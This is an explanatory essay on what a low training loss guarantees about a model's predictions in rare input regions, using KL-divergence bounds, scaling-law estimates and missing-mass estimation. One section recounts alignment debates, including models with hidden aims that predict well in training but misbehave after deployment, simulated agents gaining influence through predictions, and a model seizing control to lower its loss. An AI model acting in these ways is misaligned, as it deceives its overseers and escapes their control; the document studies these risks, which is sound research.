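# How far an optimal training loss constrains a flexible model in rare regions of its input distribution

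## The argument and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to make the loss, a measure of error, small on average over a collection of examples. The average weights each kind of input by its frequency, so an input that turns up once in a million draws contributes almost nothing to it. A model can therefore have a very low average loss and still be badly wrong about such an input. Statistical learning theory studies what a good fit to data implies about cases outside the data, including how wrong the model can be on rare inputs and what else might keep it right.

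The questions matter in practice because people also use models on unusual inputs. An attacker may search for an odd image that a classifier gets wrong, and a user may ask a text or image generator for something that rarely appeared in its training data.

### The argument in its original form

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, discussed why image classifiers fail on imperceptibly altered pictures. In the comments, readers debated the effect of conditioning a learned distribution on a very improbable event, and one gave a general argument about how much a low loss can guarantee.

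The commenter began by noting that when someone fits a model to a distribution, they can often prove a definite relation between the fitted distribution and the true one. In linear regression, for example, a statistician can compute confidence intervals for the parameters and the predictions. Such theorems often assume only that the model is at an optimum and flexible enough, and that the sample is large enough.

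Suppose the model has to make a prediction on an input X. If the sample is big enough, it contains many training points similar to X, and a wrong prediction around X raises the loss on all of them. If the model is flexible, some setting of its parameters corrects the predictions around X without changing the others. If the model is at an optimum, no such correction can lower the loss. So the predictions around X must already be approximately right.

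The argument applies only where there are training points nearby. The commenter argued that even if the strange inputs belong to the true distribution, as an exponentially small part of it, they have only an exponentially small effect on the loss, so an optimal loss is "exponentially weakly informative" about them. Flexibility then allows errors, because a model that can change its predictions around X without affecting the rest can make them worse as well as better.

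Coin flips illustrate the word "exponentially". One particular sequence of n fair flips has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a million for twenty flips and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a hundred. In long texts, large images and long series of actions, each further element likewise usually multiplies the probability by a factor below one. The probability of a region made up of a few specific long outcomes therefore shrinks exponentially with their length. If the loss inside the region stays bounded, the region's effect on the average loss shrinks in proportion to that probability.

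The argument does not depend on neural networks. *Learning Statistical Models Which Predict Well Across Many Rare Categories*, a set of working notes on a statistician's version of the problem, defines the risk of each category of cases as the average loss within it. The overall risk weights each category's risk by the category's probability, so a model can come close to the lowest possible overall risk while making large errors in very improbable categories.

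The commenter conceded in a parenthesis that overfitting and double descent complicate the picture, and added, "I think the gist of the argument goes through". Overfitting means that a model fits random quirks of its training sample as well as the underlying pattern. In double descent, the error on new data rises as a model's size nears the point where it can just fit every training example, then falls as the model grows beyond that point. The commenter did not work out how either one affects the argument.

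The argument is still a sketch, and its least precise term is "optimal". A model can be optimal over the whole distribution or over a finite sample, and these allow different errors in rare regions. Distinguishing them requires somewhat stricter terms than a forum comment has to use.

### Distributions and losses

The *input distribution* describes how often each possible input occurs. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a post on the theory of neural-network training, uses one of the simplest, in which the inputs are single numbers that follow the bell curve with mean zero and variance one. About 95% of draws from it fall between −2 and 2, and about one in a million lies above 4.75. Nobody can write down the distribution for photographs or text, so people have only samples from it.

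A *loss* is a number that scores one prediction against what happened, with lower numbers for better predictions. If a forecaster predicts 20 degrees and the day reaches 23, the squared-error loss is 9.

The *population loss* is the average loss over the whole distribution, and the *training loss* is the average over the finite sample the model learned from. Suppose the forecaster tunes a formula on last year's 365 days. The training loss is the formula's average error on those days. The population loss is its average error over all the days the same climate could produce. She can estimate the population loss from new days but cannot compute it exactly.

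A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* points out that averaging the loss over the distribution and letting the sample size go to infinity are separate idealisations. People often call the population loss the loss "with infinite data", which can confuse the two. The average is defined for any fixed model, including one that learned from ten examples, while the limit concerns which model training arrives at as examples accumulate. The difference is large for rare inputs, because the population loss includes every rare region, weighted by its probability, but a sample may need to be enormous before it contains a single example from one of them.

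Even a perfect predictor has some loss when the outcome is partly chance. Under squared error, the best forecast for the roll of a fair die is 3.5, which has an average loss of 2.92. Always forecasting 4 gives an average loss of 3.17. The difference of 0.25 is the *excess loss*, which is the population loss minus the lowest population loss that any predictor could reach. A model is at the *exact optimum* if its excess loss is zero, and at a *near-optimum* if its excess loss is small but positive. Realistically, training can reach a near-optimum at best.

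### Log loss and KL divergence

Many models output probabilities, and the usual loss for them is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* mentions it as a typical choice for image classifiers, where the outcome is the correct label. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The loss is 0.11 nats if the model gave the outcome probability 0.9, 0.69 nats if it gave 0.5, and 2.30 nats if it gave 0.1. It grows without bound as the probability approaches zero.

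The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far a model's distribution Q is from the true distribution P. *Calibrating Generative Models* (2025) gives the standard definition, an average log ratio. For an outcome y that can take a limited number of values it reads

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ],

where the sum runs over the values of y. The logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts, ln P(y) and −ln Q(y). The average of −ln Q(y) under P is the log loss of the model. The average of ln P(y) does not involve the model at all, and it equals minus the log loss that P itself would have. KL divergence is therefore the excess log loss, in nats, of using Q when the truth is P. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

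Much of machine learning amounts to minimising a KL divergence. *Matching probabilistic models*, a set of teaching notes, shows that if we drop the term that does not depend on the parameters and replace the average over the unknown distribution with an average over the dataset, we get the familiar rule of choosing the parameters under which the data are most likely. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) applies the same view to pre-training, the long first phase in which a generative model learns from a large body of data. Replacing one average with the other is harmless where the data are dense, but in a region where the dataset has very few examples, the two averages can be almost unrelated.

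The order of P and Q matters. If rain has a true chance of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 nats, but swapping the two probabilities raises it to 0.51 nats. For rare regions the relevant order is the one above, which averages over the true distribution, because ordinary training on data minimises the divergence in that order.

### Flexible models and inductive bias

A *flexible model* can change its predictions in one region without changing them elsewhere. The extreme case is a table with a separate entry for every kind of input, since anyone can overwrite one entry without affecting the others. Linear regression, the commenter's example of a setting with good theorems, is quite inflexible in this sense. It fits a straight line to the data, and any change to the line's slope or height changes the predictions almost everywhere. Its confidence intervals for inputs far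 from the data also depend on the assumption that the true relationship is a straight line.

When several models fit the training data equally well, something other than the training loss has to select one. Whatever in the architecture and training procedure does this is called the *inductive bias*. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school, on work by Polson and Sokolov illustrates this with the series −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add four" reproduces the series and gives 15 as the next number. The rule "replace x by (−x³ + 9x² + 23)/11" also reproduces the series, but gives about −19.9 next. Almost everyone prefers the first rule because of what they assumed before they saw the numbers.

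Neural networks are in the same position on a much larger scale. According to *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a network well past the size needed to fit every training example, including the noise, can do so in many ways, and training tends to settle on a simple one. This tendency may produce good predictions where the loss does not constrain the network. However, the low loss does not explain why those predictions are good, and a different architecture with an equally low loss might predict something else there.

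### Rare, impossible and unfamiliar inputs

A *rare region* is a set A of inputs whose total probability δ under the training distribution is small but not zero. The definition uses a set because single inputs often have probability zero, even typical ones. Under a standard normal distribution, for example, every exact number has probability zero, but the set of numbers above 4.75 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶.

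A region with δ = 0 is impossible under the distribution. If every photograph in the population is black and white, colour photographs form such a region. Their loss does not contribute to the population loss, so a model that reaches the exact optimum could still make any prediction about them. If δ is positive, however small, the region does contribute. Whether this constrains the model's predictions there depends on how close the model is to the optimum. A finite sample may not distinguish the two cases, since it can easily contain no examples from either kind of region.

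*Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, a post on altered images that fool classifiers, notes that things in high-dimensional spaces can be extremely rare in relative frequency and still very numerous. For example, consider a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. About 54% of all possible sequences of a hundred flips contain fifty heads or fewer, but the probability that a hundred flips of this coin produce one of them is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴.

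The probability δ of a rare region is its probability under the process that generated the training data, and human surprise is an unreliable guide to it. Someone who knows no Finnish finds every Finnish sentence strange, but Finnish may make up a solid share of a language model's training text. Conversely, a photograph with a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise looks ordinary to people, though cameras practically never produce that pattern.

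### A predictor with two contexts

In a small numerical example of the argument, a model gives the probability that the answer to a question is "yes". Its input shows which of two contexts applies. The rare context has probability δ = 10⁻⁶, and the common context has probability 1 − δ. The model's answer is exactly right in the common context, but in the rare context it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 when the true probability is 0.9.

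The excess log loss within the rare context follows from the definition of KL divergence. "Yes" occurs with probability 0.9 and contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1). "No" occurs with probability 0.1 and contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9). The two logarithms are ln 9 and −ln 9, so the sum is

(0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats.

This is a bad error by ordinary standards. In the rare context, the model has an average loss of 2.08 nats, while the best possible predictor would have 0.33. A predictor that knew nothing and always gave 0.5 would have 0.69, far less than the model. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.001 would do even worse, with an excess of 5.89 nats. The excess of 1.76 nats here is conditional on being in the rare context and does not yet include the context's weight in the population loss.

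The example also allows the commenter's three premises to be stated in testable form. The first is that the model is optimal. The model described here is not exactly optimal, since correcting its one wrong number would lower the population loss, but it remains open how close to the optimum it is and whether any training procedure or evaluation would detect the difference. The second is that the model is flexible. A table with one entry per context is flexible, but a network that uses the same parameters in both contexts may be unable to get the rare one so wrong without also doing worse on the common one. The third is that the sample is large, which for a rare region has to mean large compared with 1/δ. A million training examples include, on average, only one from the rare context, and there is a 37% chance that they include none.

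## What an optimal loss implies about a region of given probability

What an optimal loss implies about a rare region depends on whether "optimal" means the lowest possible population loss, a population loss close to the lowest, or the lowest loss on a finite sample.

### The exact optimum

A loss is *proper* if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest average loss, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a higher one. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, show what goes wrong without this property, using the linear loss, which is minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Suppose two outcomes have true probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. A model that reports these values has an average linear loss of about −0.56, while a model that reports 0 and 1 has a lower loss of about −0.67. Minimising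 the linear loss would therefore make a model certain of the more likely outcome, even with unlimited data.

Log loss is strictly proper because its excess over the minimum is a KL divergence, which is zero only if the predicted and true distributions agree. Squared error is likewise minimized only by the true mean. Accuracy is a weaker constraint because it depends only on the chosen label. If a picture shows a cat with probability 0.9, classifiers that give "cat" 0.6 and 0.9 pick the same label, so the highest possible accuracy determines the label but not the probability.

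For a model that predicts an outcome from an input, the excess log loss at one input is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the outcome given that input and the model's distribution. The total excess loss is the average of these divergences over the input distribution. Because no divergence can be negative, the average is zero only if the divergence is zero at every input outside a set of probability zero. At the exact optimum, the model therefore matches the true distribution everywhere outside such a set.

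Suppose a rare region A has probability δ > 0. Any exceptional inputs in A have total probability zero, so an exactly optimal model is right almost everywhere in A. This is as true for δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as for δ = 10⁻⁶. In the two-context example, an exactly optimal model must give "yes" a probability of 0.9 in the rare context, because any other probability would leave some excess loss.

The commenter's claim that an optimal loss is "exponentially weakly informative" about rare inputs is therefore wrong if "optimal" means exactly optimal. A positive error in a region of probability δ raises the loss above the optimum however small δ is, unless δ = 0.

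An optimal loss rules out errors even at single inputs if the model and the truth both vary continuously with the input. Suppose they differ at the point 4.8 on the number line. By continuity they also differ on a small interval around 4.8. The bell curve gives every interval positive probability, so the excess loss could not be zero. Most neural networks are continuous functions, so if the truth is also continuous, a network at an exact optimum could be wrong only in whole regions of zero probability, like the colour photographs in the black-and-white example.

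Exact optimality is also a stronger condition than having the lowest loss within some family of models. Haghtalab and colleagues modelled a distribution of English words, mixed with 12% French and German ones, using character trigrams, which predict each letter from the two before it. The trigram model they trained to minimise log loss had a loss of 11.25 nats per word, 3.80 more than the true distribution's 7.45. A second model had a worse log loss, 12.26, but represented the common English words better. Log loss heavily penalises very small probabilities for words that do occur. Minimising it reduced that penalty on the foreign words but made the first model less accurate on English. The uniqueness result does not apply to a model like this, which can be the best of its family and still be wrong about common inputs as well as rare ones.

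### A small excess loss

To see what a near-optimum guarantees, let E be the total excess loss of a model, E_A its average excess loss on inputs in A, and E_rest its average excess loss on all other inputs. Each average counts in proportion to the probability of its region:

E = δ × E_A + (1 − δ) × E_rest.

This is the split by category in *Learning Statistical Models Which Predict Well Across Many Rare Categories*, applied to excess loss and to two categories. Under a proper loss neither E_A nor E_rest can be negative, because no predictor does better on average than the true probabilities, in any region. If we drop the last term, we get δ × E_A ≤ E, and so

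E_A ≤ E / δ.

The average excess loss in a region is at most the total excess loss divided by the region's probability.

If the model is flexible, this bound cannot be improved. We can change an exactly optimal model's predictions on A alone until the average excess loss there is E/δ. The predictions elsewhere are still optimal, so E_rest is zero and the total excess is δ × E/δ = E. Under log loss such a change always exists, because a model can give an outcome as small a probability as we like. Other losses are bounded. For example, the squared error of a probability never exceeds 1, so under squared error the bound excludes nothing once E is larger than δ.

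In the two-context example, the model's excess of 1.76 nats in the rare context adds 1.76 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the population loss. If we know only that a model's total excess is 0.01 nats, the bound on its excess in the rare context is 0.01/10⁻⁶, or 10,000 nats. A model could satisfy this bound while giving "yes" a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸²⁵ there, when the true probability is 0.9. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.1 nats in the rare context, we would have to know that the total excess is at most 10⁻⁷ nats.

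Pinsker's inequality, which Haghtalab and colleagues also use, converts an excess log loss into a limit on errors in the model's probabilities. For a question with two possible answers, if the average excess is E_A nats, the model's probability is off by at most √(E_A/2) on average. A total excess of 0.01 nats gives the following limits.

| Probability of the region | Largest average excess loss in it | Largest average error in the probability |
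|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.02 nats | 0.10 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 nats | 0.22 |
| 1/100 | 1 nat | 0.71 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 nats | no limit |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10,000 nats | no limit |

The last column gives no limit once the excess loss in the region reaches 2 nats, because Pinsker's inequality then allows an error of 1, the largest possible error in a probability.

The same inequality holds for the distribution as a whole, but it still constrains rare regions only weakly. Haghtalab and colleagues call a loss *strongly proper* if any candidate distribution far from the true one must have a clearly higher loss, and log loss qualifies. They measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, so a rare region has little weight in that sum too. In the two-context example, the model's distribution over contexts and answers is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ away from the true one, even though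 its answer in the rare context is nearly the reverse of the right one.

Near an optimum, correcting the predictions around an input can lower the loss by at most E. The commenter's argument therefore holds almost completely for a region with half the probability but fails for the rare context, much as the commenter said. The word "exponentially" fits this case because the excess loss that the bound allows in a region doubles each time a further coin flip halves the region's probability.

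Training also tends to leave errors where they add least to the average loss. Suppose the model is a table that stores one number per context, the log-odds of "yes", and each training step moves that number in proportion to the slope of the population loss. The slope is the probability of the context times the difference between the model's answer and the true one. In the rare context it is 10⁻⁶ × (0.1 − 0.9), or −8 × 10⁻⁷. With a step size of 1, training needs about 3.6 million steps to raise the answer from 0.1 to 0.5. In a context with nearly all of the probability, it needs only four. Practical training methods rescale their steps, and networks share parameters between contexts, so real training times can be very different. Still, a training run that stops when the average loss levels off may stop long before it has corrected the rare entries.

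### How the cost compares with the loss of language models

Whether an excess of 10⁻⁶ nats is small in practice depends on how close real models come to the optimum. Language models are a convenient case. They predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers summarise their losses in *scaling laws*, formulas that give the loss for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, together with a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula again and obtained

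L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The first term, the *irreducible loss*, is the loss that remains as N and D grow without limit, so the other two terms estimate the excess loss. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, each of these two terms is about 0.08 nats per token, for a total of about 0.16.

The mistake in the two-context example would increase that excess by about one part in 90,000. For a region with a millionth of the tokens, the bound is about 160,000 nats. Pinsker's inequality starts to limit the errors only in regions that hold more than about 8% of the tokens, which are not rare. Larger models would not soon change this. According to the formula, reducing the excess to 1.76 × 10⁻⁶ nats would take roughly 10¹⁴ times as many parameters and 3 × 10¹³ times as many tokens, far outside the range of the models used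 to fit it.

All of this depends on an estimate of the irreducible term. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.6934, and with their parameters the same model has an excess of about 0.23 nats instead of 0.16. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it from 240 training runs, reading the losses off the colours of a published chart with an accuracy of about 0.01. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they report a standard error of 0.03 for their own estimate.

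Uncertainty about model size matters much less. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%. They found that the choice of interpretation did not meaningfully affect the scaling-law estimates. Changing N by that much would change the parameter term by only about 5%, or 0.004 nats.

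The irreducible term also depends on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fitted values of 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) estimates the irreducible loss from fitted curves where possible, but for a few groups of models that do not vary enough in size or training data, it uses the lowest loss that any of them achieved. The best model in such a group then has an excess of zero by construction, which does not show that its loss is optimal. Even a good fit only extrapolates the losses of one kind of model. A quite different predictor might do better than the fitted limit, in which case the true excess is larger than the formula gives.

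The final loss also depends on the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed usually end at slightly different losses. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) gives a rough sense of the size of these differences. It fits a scaling law to six runs without repeated data, each evaluated once on the same held-out text, and the curve matches their losses to within about 0.015 nats. This residual doesn't measure seed differences directly, because it includes any error in the shape of the curve, and because a curve with three adjustable numbers can follow six points closely even if they scatter. But it is about 8,500 times what the mistake in the rare context adds to the loss, so seed differences could be far smaller than the residual and still hide the mistake.

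### The optimum on a finite sample

If the n training examples are independent draws, the probability that none of them falls in A is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nδ) when δ is small. For the rare context, with δ = 10⁻⁶, this probability is 0.90 with a hundred thousand examples, 0.37 with a million and 0.00005 with ten million.

If the sample misses A, the model's predictions there have zero weight in the training loss, however long the model is optimised on that sample. A flexible model can therefore reach the lowest possible training loss and give any answer in A. The population loss does include A, and at its exact optimum even a very small weight is enough to force the right answer there.

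A few examples from the rare context are not much better than none. Suppose the sample contains one, and its answer is "yes". A table minimizes training log loss by giving "yes" a probability of 1. The true probability is 0.9, so the table gives zero probability to an answer that occurs 10% of the time, and its population loss is infinite. Ten examples still have a 35% chance of all being "yes", which would lead to the same infinite loss. With a hundred examples, the fraction of "yes" answers is typically within about 0.03 of the true probability, but collecting that many from this context would take a sample of about a hundred million.

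A training set needs about 3/δ examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one from a region of probability δ, and perhaps 100/δ to give a reasonable estimate of a probability within that region.

Real data often cover rare regions less reliably than independent draws would, because similar examples come together. Suppose a sample of ten million tokens consists of ten thousand documents of a thousand tokens each, and the rare tokens fill whole documents, one document in a million. The chance that the sample misses the region then depends on the number of documents, and is e^(−0.01), or about 99%. With ten million independent tokens, it would be e^(−10), or about 0.005%.

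Haghtalab and colleagues describe two ways a small sample can mislead. A candidate far from the true distribution may have a lower loss on the sample than the true distribution does, and a candidate's loss on the sample may be far from its population loss. Both happen in the rare context. After a single "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 1 has no loss on that example, while the true distribution has a loss of 0.11 nats. A model that gives "no" a probability of e^(−1000) has almost no loss on that example, but a loss of 1,000 nats when a "no" occurs.

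They prove that log loss avoids both problems, with a manageable number of samples, if the candidates are *calibrated*, meaning that the outcomes to which a candidate gives probability t have an average true probability of t. However, the number of samples the theorem requires grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the distance between the candidate and the truth, summed over all outcomes as before. An error within a region of probability 10⁻⁶ can produce a distance of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶, for which 1/ε⁴ is about 6 × 10²². The theorem is therefore useful for errors that affect a substantial part of the distribution, but it gives no practical assurance about a rare region.

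### Inputs that no real process produces

It is unclear what the right prediction would be for an input that the distribution never produces. The true probability of an outcome given an input is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the input. Here both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. We need a definition that goes beyond the distribution to say whether a model's prediction on such an input is optimal.

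Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, came across this problem when they asked what a loss function would produce if training worked perfectly. Evan Hubinger assessed several plans for safe AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). For each plan he asked about *outer alignment*, which is whether we would like a model that was really trying to optimise its training objective. In his stricter version, a loss function is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals.

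The definition depends heavily on the word "optimally". In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger refers to the limit of perfect training and infinite data, and he adds in a footnote that he wants the model to "always have optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters". This criterion applies to each input separately rather than to an average, so an input that the model encounters once counts as much as one it encounters every day. δ therefore plays no part, and there is no allowance for small errors. However, the criterion places no requirement on inputs that the model never encounters. Since a model only ever encounters finitely many inputs, a table with the right answers to those inputs would satisfy the criterion, whatever answers it gave to others.

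Lukas Finnveden based an argument on this reading in his essay *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. Hubinger had suggested that systems trained only to predict may be unsafe even at the optimum. In his view, ideal prediction amounts to Bayesian reasoning from a *universal prior*, which assigns some probability to every computer program that could have generated the data. The worry is that some of these programs contain simulated agents who predict accurately for a while to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions, and then use that influence.

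Finnveden replied that there are many universal priors, which give different predictions. If optimal means optimal on everything the model ever encounters, the best prior is the one that predicts all of it correctly, and an agent cannot use its predictions to gain power without making some of them worse. For example, a model that answers every science question correctly cannot change an answer without making it wrong. This is the uniqueness argument applied to each input the model encounters instead of each region with positive probability.

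He conceded that it is very hard to tell whether a model is optimal in this sense. A system with hidden aims could predict well on all the training and validation data and sacrifice accuracy only after deployment. The inputs on which it misbehaves could be missing from the sample or too rare to noticeably affect the average, so neither a low training loss nor a low estimate of the population loss would rule out such a system.

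The proof also assumed that the prediction does not affect the outcome. If it does, uniqueness can fail even on common inputs. Finnveden discusses models whose predictions change what people do. Suppose depositors believe a forecaster, so that a bank fails if she predicts failure and survives if she predicts survival. Either forecast would come true and have zero loss, so the loss cannot select between them. For such cases, Finnveden would check every combination of optimal predictions, because Hubinger's definition requires all optimal models to be aligned.

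It is also unclear whether an optimal model should minimize its total loss or its loss on each question. In the comments on the essay, Finnveden granted that a language model whose goal was the lowest total loss over the history of the world might do best by taking over the world and feeding itself easy questions. He preferred to call a model optimal if it correctly predicts every word it is asked to predict. He expected ordinary training to select for this, and gave the example of an answer that incurs a small penalty but leads to ten easy questions. Each time the network gives that answer, training makes it less likely to do so again, so in the long run it should learn to avoid it. The other commenter tentatively agreed for the simplest form of training, but thought the result could reverse if an outer procedure tunes the training settings according to the overall loss.

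According to Finnveden, how to define the right answer on a strange input depends on where the labels come from. A program can check who won a game of chess, however odd the position, and a camera eventually records what happened in front of it. If people label the data, we can define the right answer as the one they would give if shown the input. This works even for an input with δ = 0, such as an altered photograph that no camera would produce.

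In practice, that label can be hard to obtain. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that no program can check whether an altered picture is an adversarial example, because the term refers to pictures that look normal to people. In the comments, Wei Dai noted that training against altered pictures usually assumes that any picture close enough to a labelled one has the same label. He doubted that this assumption carries over to judging how good a situation is. People could supply those labels, but this would be slow and costly, and they may also misjudge some inputs.

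Unlabelled text presents a more basic difficulty. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from a large body of existing internet text, with no separate labeller. If a prompt begins "Hi I'm Lukas and", the model has to infer who is probably writing and in what circumstances. Finnveden contrasts this with predicting what a random person would write after finding that they had just typed those words, which would be a very strange situation. The model has to estimate the probability of a continuation given that the prompt occurred naturally. For most possible prompts, the existing internet contains far too little text to determine that probability, so Finnveden looked for a hypothetical process that would generate much more.

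His first candidate takes a universal prior and updates it on the training data. He rejected this because it brings back the worry about simulated agents, and almost no loss function would then be outer aligned. His second candidate is the way people would generalise if they became very good at predicting the training text. He objected that we also want to judge systems far more capable than people.

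The third candidate uses quantum randomness. It starts with all the futures that could have followed some past moment, such as the creation of the internet, weighted by their quantum probabilities. It keeps only those that contain, in 2020, a model with GPT-3's architecture and exactly its training data. Most of these futures also contain text that the researchers did not use, and the distribution of that text is the ground truth. Finnveden thought that this mostly gives sensible answers but found it contrived. He also noticed a problem with very improbable prompts. A text from 2020 containing the correct factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, would be so unlikely that the futures containing it might be very odd, and text from those futures would determine the "right" continuation.

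One reader objected that this approach makes the model assume it is not inside a simulation, which might be false. Finnveden answered that the model only has to be right about the actual world, and that with infinite data from the right distribution it would detect any simulators who intervened. But he agreed that nobody can guarantee such data in practice. Another reader thought the argument about simulated agents could be settled more simply, because it concerns what happens after finite data and disappears in the infinite limit. That reader still disliked defining alignment "at optimum", largely because it is hard to say which distribution the optimum refers to.

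A third commenter argued that "prediction" is not a well-defined optimisation problem. Even with the loss function fixed, there is no average to minimise until someone specifies a prior or a distribution. Optimal prediction looks harmless if we choose the distribution that the model will meet after deployment, but only because this assumes away the difficult part, which is predicting that distribution. The commenter considered only the human-based candidate feasible. They thought the other two would probably predict the future well enough to bring back the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts, and that the quantum one would also need a theory of quantum gravity.

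The third objection seems right to me as far as rare regions are concerned, and it also applies to the bound E/δ.

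## One rare region and the sum of all rare regions

The bound E/δ applies to a single region chosen in advance. A model with a total excess loss of 0.01 nats can make the two-context example's mistake in any one region that has a millionth of the probability. But it cannot make the mistake in six thousand such regions, because each one adds 1.76 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the total, which would then exceed 0.01 nats.

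### An average over many regions

Suppose K regions don't overlap and each has probability δ, so that together they hold probability μ = Kδ. Let s be the share of them in which the average excess loss is above t. There are sK such regions and each adds at least δt to the total excess E, which the other regions cannot reduce. So sK × δt ≤ E, and because Kδ = μ,

s ≤ E / (μt).

The bound no longer depends on the probability δ of a single region, only on the regions' total probability. It is therefore the same for a thousand fairly rare regions as for a billion extremely rare ones with the same total.

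If μ is 0.1 and each region has a probability of one in a million, there are 100,000 regions. With a total excess of 0.01 nats and t = 1.76, the bound is 0.01/0.176, or about 6%, so at least 94% of the regions must be free of a mistake as bad as the one in the example. The model could still have a smaller excess of 0.1 nats in every region, because the bound is 100% at t = 0.1.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the total excess grows or the regions hold less probability. The table gives the largest share of regions that can have an excess above 1.76 nats when the total excess is 0.01 nats and when it is 0.16 nats, the earlier estimate for Chinchilla.

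| Probability of all the regions together | Total excess 0.01 nats | Total excess 0.16 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 57% | no limit |

If the regions differ in probability, then by the same reasoning the bad ones have a combined probability of at most E/t. For the excess of 0.01 nats, this bound is 0.57% of the whole distribution.

The bound doesn't cover a region that someone picks because the model is wrong there or because the region is important. If the model is wrong in 5,700 of the 100,000 regions, an adversary who can check its answers will find one of them after about 18 random tries on average, and a cleverer search may need fewer. An engineer who wants to know how a model would advise the operators of a failing reactor cares about that one case, which may well be among the 5,700. If few people have written about such cases and the model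 has learned little about them, it may even be more likely than average to be wrong there.

The averaging bound is useful only where rare regions together hold a lot of probability, a pattern known as a *long tail*. Text has a long tail. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, found that more than half of the distinct words in the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard test collection appeared only once.

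### Estimating the probability of everything unseen

The *missing mass* of a sample is the total probability of all the kinds of input that the sample does not contain. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the number of examples. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher records twenty sightings: nine sparrows, five blackbirds, three robins, a heron, a kingfisher and an owl. Three species appear once, so the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 3/20, or 15%. This estimate comes from setting aside each sighting in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other nineteen. It is missing only for the heron, the kingfisher and the owl, or three cases out of twenty. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022)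 uses this leave-one-out method to extend the estimate to inputs such as photographs, which never repeat exactly. An example then counts as new if no other example lies within a chosen distance of it, so the estimate depends on how distance is measured.

A species with probability θ is absent from n − 1 sightings with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected missing mass after n − 1 sightings is the sum of θ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species. The same species appears exactly once in n sightings with probability nθ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all species and dividing by n gives the same expected missing mass, so the estimate is right on average for a sample one sighting smaller.

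The estimate of the missing mass is very rough with twenty sightings. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for the worst-case distribution. The typical error is therefore up to 17 percentage points for twenty examples and 0.08 points for a million. An error of 0.08 points is still large if the true missing mass is only 0.05%, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that for distributions with a power-law tail, where frequency falls as a fixed power of rank, the estimate's relative error shrinks at the best achievable rate, up to a slowly varying factor.

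So we can estimate fairly well the total probability of everything missing from a sample, but we can't use the sample to identify what is missing. The birdwatcher can expect a new species in about one sighting in seven, but she can't tell from her notes which species it will be.

### A learner that only remembers

Hutter used the missing mass to explain how a model's error falls as its training set grows. In his setup, each input is one of infinitely many items, each with a fixed correct label. The learner is a table that gives the right label for every item it has seen and fails on all others. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the expected missing mass, the sum of θ(1 − θ)ⁿ over all items, where θ is the item's probability.

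Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−(1+α), for some positive α. A sample of size n usually contains the items with probability above about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+α)) items. The rest of the list holds a probability proportional to that number raised to the power −α. The error is therefore proportional to

n^(−α/(1+α)).

For α = 1, the most common item makes up 61% of inputs, the next 15%, and the 780th about one in a million. After a million examples, the learner fails on about 0.07% of inputs. (Hutter's continuous approximation scales the frequencies slightly differently and gives 0.09%.) About 84% of this error comes from items rarer than one in a million. No single item adds more than 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the expected error, but the total error is nearly 1,900 times that maximum.

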